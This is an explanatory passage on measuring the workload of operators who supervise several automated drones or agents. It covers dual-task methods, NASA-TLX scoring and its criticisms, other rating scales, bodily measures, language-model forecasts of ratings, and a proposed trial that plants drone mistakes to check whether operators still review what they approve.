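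People also differ in which task they put first. Jansen, van Egmond and de Ridder (2016), in *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking*, describe one police officer who missed radio messages because he concentrated on the road, and another who paid more attention to the radio and committed traffic violations. In their experiments, people played a driving game while listening to news items they would have to answer questions about. Without instructions, some favoured the driving and others the news. Instructions to put one task first had no significant effect in the second experiment, but they had one in the third, after people had had more practice doing both tasks together.

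Besides being told to put the drones first, the operator therefore needs to practise doing both tasks together, and the experimenter needs to report the results for both. Comparing each person's results across conditions removes the effect of a constant preference for one task, but not of a preference that changes with the condition. For example, someone who finds an automated display dull may pay more attention to the vibrations for that reason alone.

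### Use in real operations

An operator who is doing arithmetic as a second task might miss a real emergency. Simulators avoid this danger, but mistakes in a simulator harm nobody, so people may divide their attention differently than they would at work. ISO allows tests on open roads if the experimenters address the safety concerns. Monk and colleagues avoided motorways, kept to roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less and chose times with little traffic, but a rescue service can't schedule its rescues for quiet times.

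Embedded tasks are safer during real work. If the commander already sends the operator questions, software can time the answers without adding to the operator's work. The operator can also leave a routine question unanswered while a drone is in trouble, and the delay is a sign of how busy they are.

Good performance on a secondary task doesn't prove that the operation is safe. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds. This takes little thought, so it may hardly affect performance on the detection response task, but it greatly increases the risk of a crash. Similarly, a drone operator could respond to every vibration used as a signal in the task while watching the wrong drone.

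## Measuring workload with rating scales, and why measures disagree

An operator who answers every vibration may be coping easily or straining to keep up. Experimenters usually find out which by asking the operator, most often with the NASA-TLX rating scale. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Two operators can therefore search equally well under very different workloads, and a record of their searches won't show the difference.

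### Scoring NASA-TLX

After a session, the operator marks six scales. Each is a line divided into 20 equal steps, and software converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a higher number means more workload on every scale. NASA warns in its manual that this order has confused some people.

The operator then sees the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and chooses the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it, from 0 to 5. The table shows invented answers for an operator who has just supervised seven drones through a squall.

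| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering and searching | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, turning and other physical activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the work | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | Success in meeting the goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
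| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | 350 | 15 | 1,120 |

The weighted score is 1,120 / 15, or 74.7. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 350 / 6, or 58.3. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which hardly matters to someone at a console but has a sixth of the weight in the simple average. The other five ratings average 68.

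The weights also affect how much an improvement changes the score. If a new display cut this operator's temporal demand from 90 to 60, the weighted score would fall by 10 points and the unweighted one by 5.

Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. In 16 experiments with an earlier version of the questionnaire, weighted scores varied about 20 per cent less between people than single ratings of overall workload did, and unweighted averages fell in between. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two scores, and the unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the full procedure because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases, as they do here.

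When the same people try two displays for the same job, the unweighted score is usually enough if the researchers also report the six ratings separately. If they collect weights, they should use the same set for both displays. Otherwise the score could change because an operator made different choices in the paired comparisons that set the weights, even if every rating stayed the same.

### Temporal demand

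Of the six ratings, temporal demand is the most closely related to time pressure. Its importance depends on the job. One of Hart and Staveland's simulations, POPCORN, resembled supervising several agents. Tasks waited in a confined area of the screen and popped out when someone selected them, and automatic subsystems then performed them. The experimenters raised the workload mainly through time pressure, for example by requiring extra operations on tasks people had put off.

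In this simulation, ratings of time pressure accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in overall workload ratings, compared with 36 per cent across all the experiments and 13 per cent in flight simulations. Only ratings of task difficulty accounted for more, at 59 per cent. These figures come from the earlier version of the questionnaire, which had a scale for time pressure instead of the temporal demand scale in NASA-TLX.

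People rate temporal demand for a whole session, so a low rating does not prove that the operator had enough time for every decision. For example, if the only request in an hour expires after 20 seconds, an operator could miss it and still truthfully describe the hour as leisurely.

### Shorter and more frequent ratings

US Air Force researchers developed the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) in the early 1980s. It has only three scales: time load, mental effort and psychological stress. Each has three levels. Before the experiment, each person sorts 27 cards, one for each possible combination of levels, from the lowest workload to the highest, and the researchers use that order to convert each combination into a score. During the trial, the operator gives only three short answers.

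SWAT's time scale makes it suitable for supervision, and the card sorting shows how each person weighs one kind of load against another. But sorting 27 cards takes time, and because each scale has only three levels, an operator may give the same ratings for supervising four drones as for five. According to *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, use of SWAT grew only modestly while use of NASA-TLX exploded.

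Other methods repeat one question during the task. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment, which comes from air traffic control, people rate their workload from 1 to 5 every few minutes. Suppose an operator answers every two minutes for an hour, giving a 2 on 27 occasions and a 5 the three times they answer during a squall. The average is 2.3, but the separate answers show a six-minute period when the operator felt overloaded. A single questionnaire at the end could easily miss that period.

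*Investigating the Task Load* cites research by Hendy and colleagues in which a single scale gave a good estimate of a person's workload. However, a single scale does not show whether the workload came from time pressure or, say, frustration with the display. Asking for a rating also interrupts the operator, who may not answer at the busiest moments. Researchers should record these missing answers, because leaving them out would make the busiest periods look easier than they were.

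Ratings at the end of a session depend on memory. Hart and Staveland point out that people have direct access only to the most recent information. A demanding period in the last five minutes may therefore raise the final rating more than the same period at the start. Experimenters can reduce this problem by varying when the demanding period occurs.

They can also replay a recording of the session and stop it every few minutes for a rating, so the operator can rate each part of the squall without being interrupted during it. NASA reports that in one helicopter simulation and one supervisory control simulation, ratings given during a replay correlated highly with ratings given during the task. A high correlation shows that the replay preserved the pattern of easier and harder periods, but people could still have rated all of them somewhat lower afterwards.

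### What counts as a high score

Past scores give a rough idea of what counts as a high score. Across the experiments that Hart and Staveland analysed, the weighted scores averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 17. The invented drone operator's 74.7 would have been exceptionally high among them, but the comparison is rough because many of the tasks were simple laboratory exercises and the experiments used the earlier version of the questionnaire. Scores from the same kind of work make a fairer comparison. Hertzum (2021), for example, reviewed published scores to establish how heavy clinicians' workload is.

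A workload score can be higher than most others without the workload being dangerous. In an experiment in *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), people who read an email with a clearly formatted attachment and drafted a reply rated the task's workload at 48 on average. That is well above the average of 35 in Hart and Staveland's experiments, some of which had people fly a simulated aircraft. Drafting an email is surely less likely to overload someone than flying. The questionnaires differed slightly, and the two groups probably also used the scales differently.

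Hart gives some reasons why this happens. People tend to fit their ratings to the range of tasks in the experiment, so they may rate the same seven-drone session 75 when the other sessions have two drones and 50 when the others have twelve. An unusually hard or easy task can also shift the rating of the next one. Hart therefore thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from identifying a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job. Kuo and colleagues also report that no universal threshold exists.

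Differences in format add to the problem. The shepherding study used a 21-point scale and the robotic-arm study a 100-point one. Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* examines how scale design, rounding and reversed scales affect the results.

An organisation can still set a limit for one job. It could record ratings and late decisions over several months and find the rating above which decisions are often late. The limit would hold only for similar operators using the same questionnaire, and the organisation would have to check it again after changing the drones or the display.

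### Criticisms of the questionnaire

The most basic criticism of NASA-TLX concerns its arithmetic. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) question whether the usual calculations make sense for the kind of ratings it collects. An average makes sense only if equal distances on the scales represent equal differences in demand. People may be able to say that one task was more demanding than another, but not by how much. If so, their ratings are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race.

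Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 90 and temporal demand at 30 with display A, and both at 65 with display B. A averages 60 and B averages 65, so A looks easier. But the operator may mark 90 only for work that is close to unbearable, and the step from 65 to 90 may represent three times as much extra demand as its 25 points suggest. On a scale with equal steps, the 90 would become 140 and A would average 85, so B would look easier even though the operator's ratings had not changed.

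*Controversy in human factors constructs* defends workload scores as tools for prediction that need not correspond to a real quantity in the operator's head. A score is useful if it predicts something that matters, such as how many decisions will be late. This defence is reasonable where someone has tested the prediction, but researchers often use NASA-TLX to compare displays without testing what the scores predict. They can avoid some of the difficulty by counting how many people rated each demand higher with display A than with display B, since this count uses only the order of each person's ratings.

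The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gives NASA-TLX only 38 per cent on a checklist of good practice in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). The questionnaire passes for defining workload and explaining where its questions came from, but fails on other criteria, such as the number of participants per original question. The low score reflects how researchers developed the scale and doesn't by itself show that the ratings are misleading.

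A more serious weakness for someone supervising agents is that none of the six scales covers supervision itself. An operator can report low demand because the drones are running well or because the operator hasn't noticed them going wrong. The students who worked with the silent agent in the 2012 block experiment ranked full autonomy as the least demanding level, even though it left them least aware of what the agent was doing. Long and colleagues got more useful answers about coding agents by asking developers to rate how well they noticed when an agent needed help.

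Researchers can add questions about supervision to NASA-TLX, but Hart cautions that a modified questionnaire needs its own tests and that still calling it NASA-TLX makes results harder to compare. It is simpler to keep the six scales unchanged and ask about supervision on a separate form.

### Why ratings and performance part ways

In 1988, Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens suggested why a task can feel harder while performance improves, or the reverse. In their account, workload ratings depend mostly on how much effort people put in and how much they have to keep in mind. Performance also depends on how much that effort achieves and on whether tasks done at the same time compete for the same kind of attention.

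Workload ratings and performance can therefore disagree in several ways. An operator working for a prize may try harder, and so find more people in the water but also report a higher workload. Going from four drones to seven gives the operator more to keep track of, which can raise the ratings even when the operator still answers every request in time. If two tasks both need the operator's eyes, performance may fall much more than the ratings rise.

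People who consider their workload excessive may also drop tasks or settle for a worse result, as Hart and Staveland note. An operator who stops checking the drones' suggestions may therefore rate the workload lower and respond faster, but let more mistakes through.

Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, show how much the choice of performance measure matters. Seventy-two people did four tasks at once on a computer at low, moderate and high load. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed resources, watched for system faults and responded to messages. NASA-TLX ratings rose with the load, but accuracy changed differently in each task:

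| Task | Accuracy from low to moderate load | Accuracy from moderate to high load |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Fell slightly | Fell sharply |
| Managing resources | No significant fall | Fell |
| Watching for faults | Rose | No further change |
| Responding to messages | Rose sharply | Rose |

Response times suggest that a higher load did not help, since people took longer to respond to both messages and faults at each increase. An experimenter who had measured only accuracy on the messages would have concluded the opposite. Accuracy may have improved because people took more care over each message, or because more frequent messages kept them alert. Either would be harmless in a task without deadlines, but an operator who had to respond to drones within a fixed time could become more accurate and still miss more decisions.

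### When an extra task lowers the ratings

Ratings can also contradict the experimenter's idea of which condition is harder. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers sat in a simulated self-driving car until a voice told them to take control. Either a pedestrian had stepped into the road or a crashed car was blocking a lane. Until then, the drivers had held a conversation, done a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier, or just watched the road. They filled in NASA-TLX after each takeover.

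In the pedestrian scenario, drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration about a third lower after doing the memory task than after only watching the road, although the researchers had expected the task to raise the ratings. They also thought they had performed better after the memory task. The task did not significantly change how long the manoeuvre took, which was about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 9 with the crashed car. However, the timing began with the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, so it left out any delay in reacting to the voice, where a distraction might matter most.

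Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the road was not an easy baseline. The drivers had to stay ready for a rare event with nothing else to do, and the memory task may have given them something to focus on. Hart had similarly noted that watching for rare signals can produce very high workload ratings because it is so boring. Azimi and colleagues also offer another explanation, that the drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. A third possibility is that the takeover felt like a relief after a demanding memory task. The drivers gave one set of ratings for the whole scenario, so the results can't separate the wait from the takeover.

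If the first explanation is right, a quiet hour supervising four drones is a poor baseline for a trial. Operators might rate it as fairly demanding, which would make the increase in workload during a busier session look smaller than it was.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, question whether workload is a single quantity, because ratings, bodily signals and performance often fail to change together. Hart argues that the six scales all measure some aspect of the same thing because they correlate with each other. But one person fills in all six within a minute or so, and a generally bad impression of the session could raise every rating. Agreement with a measure from outside the questionnaire would be stronger evidence, but Matthews and colleagues find that such agreement is often lacking.

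Researchers don't have to settle this question before running a trial, but they should not combine ratings, reaction times and heart rate into one workload score. If ratings fell and missed signals rose by a similar amount, the combined score would show no change. White and colleagues found that students responded more slowly to vibrations when they had AI help but did not rate their workload differently. A combined score would have hidden much of that result.

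### Bodily measures

Heart rate, sweating, pupil size and blood oxygen in the brain change continuously, so researchers can measure them without interrupting the operator. They are most useful for showing when something changed, but the same signal has many causes. Stress from important visitors can look much like overload, as the swarm commander's sensors at Fort Campbell showed. Kuo and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which signals are most reliable.

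In the takeover experiment, drivers had fewer bursts of sweating with the memory task than when they only watched the road, about two per drive compared with five in the pedestrian scenario. This seems to support their lower ratings, but the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly, so the difference in totals may partly reflect how long each drive lasted. Blood oxygen at the front of the brain fell in some combinations of task and hazard but not in others.

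Variability in the time between heartbeats, which often falls under mental load, did not differ significantly overall. The recorded values were several times the usual level for healthy adults. Azimi and colleagues discarded a recording if the gap between heartbeats changed by more than 2.5 seconds from one beat to the next, a threshold that would let through many smaller errors from a loose wrist sensor. Such noise could have hidden an effect. Equipment also failed more often than a questionnaire would. The wrist sensor recorded nothing for four of the 38 drivers at the relevant time, and a procedural mistake made nine brain recordings unusable.

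Sale and colleagues filmed participants' faces with an ordinary webcam to avoid using special equipment. A program trained on head, eye and mouth movements identified the load level correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a program trained on task performance. Its accuracy fell to 43 per cent for people who were not in its training data, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three levels. Programs trained on a single person reached 50 per cent with two minutes of video at each load level, and 73 per cent with more video.

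These movements may partly reflect what people were doing rather than how hard they found it. At high load, participants' mouths opened more, probably because they had more messages to answer, and they looked down more, probably at the keyboard. A program trained on this task could mistake an operator who is talking a lot for an overloaded one, or miss overload in an operator who sits still while trying to work out why two drones disagree. For now, cameras and heart-rate sensors are more useful for finding moments to review in a recording than for deciding how many drones someone can supervise.

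### Forecasting ratings by simulation

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone did the task. They gave 162 people one of three jobs: drafting emails, shopping on a website or solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version, a harder version with a more complex job, and a harder version with worse material or a worse interface. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. Its predictions were best when the researchers told it to imagine being a human participant and had it do the task.

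With this method, the correlation between predicted and human ratings reached 0.83 in the chatbot task. A high correlation is easier to reach here because it compares average ratings across all six scales. A model that predicted only that typing takes little physical effort and much more mental effort would match part of the pattern.

The scores were also too low for the email and chatbot tasks. The table shows the average of the six ratings for the two tasks where people and the model differed on which harder version was worse.

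| Task | Rated by | Ordinary version | More complex job | Worse material or interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Model | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Model | 20 | 31 | 25 |

The model correctly predicted that both harder versions would score above the ordinary one, but it put the two harder versions in the wrong order. The error matters little for email, where people's ratings of the two differed by only about two points, which was not a significant difference. On the website, people clearly found the bad interface worse than the complex job. The model did not account for one of that interface's main annoyances, which was that product names appeared only when the user moved the pointer over a picture.

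A designer could use such forecasts to find obvious problems in an early display before recruiting operators. Using them to choose between two different displays would be riskier, because the model got that kind of comparison wrong. Also, none of the tasks involved supervising several agents. Much of the workload in that job comes from two requests arriving together or from forgetting what a drone was doing, and neither happens in a simulation where one agent works through one task at a time.

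### A set of measures for a multi-agent trial

Suppose a rescue service wants to know whether its operators can supervise seven drones instead of four. It could have 24 operators supervise each number for an hour, in varying order, with a squall at a different time in each session. It would need several measures of workload, because each one misses something.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it would reveal |
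|---|---|---|
| Late requests | Log when each problem began, when the operator opened it and when the drone was safe | How often decisions miss their time budget, and whether the delay came from noticing, queueing or deciding |
| Planted mistakes | Have the drones make a few wrong proposals | Whether operators still review what they approve |
| Response to vibrations | Use the detection response task in an extra session with each number of drones | How much attention is left for an emergency |
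| One-question ratings | Replay the recording and stop every five minutes | When operators felt overloaded |
| NASA-TLX | Collect it after each session and report all six ratings | Whether time pressure, mental demand or something else made the work hard |
| Questions about the drones | Ask at natural pauses where each drone is heading and which will need help next, then check against the log | Whether operators know what is going on |
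| Heart rate | Record it continuously, starting with a period of rest | Which moments to examine more closely |

The log and the planted mistakes should carry the most weight, because they record the failures that the service wants to prevent. Planted mistakes have to be rare, or operators will learn to distrust the drones more than they would at work. Five per session would still give 120 chances to catch a mistake for each number of drones tested. Operators would need to know beforehand that the trial may include planted mistakes, but not when they will occur.

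The other measures help explain the result. If late requests stay rare with seven drones but temporal demand rises and operators miss many more vibrations, they are coping by using up their spare capacity. Seven drones might then be safe in calm weather, with a second operator on call for squalls. If the ratings hardly change and operators answer requests faster but catch fewer planted mistakes, they are probably approving proposals without reading them. The service would then need fewer or better requests before it added any drones.

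If supervisors notice problems late, rate their workload low, and give wrong answers about where the drones are heading, that would suggest opacity or boredom. Going back to four drones might not help with either, and could make the boredom worse. A better first remedy would be a display that shows each drone's next move and how long it can be left alone, which the service could test with the same measures.

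If the service can't do all of this, it should drop the heart-rate recording first and the vibrations next. The log takes almost no work once the software exists, and NASA-TLX takes a few minutes per session. The planted mistakes take more preparation but are worth keeping, because neither the log nor the ratings can show careless approval.
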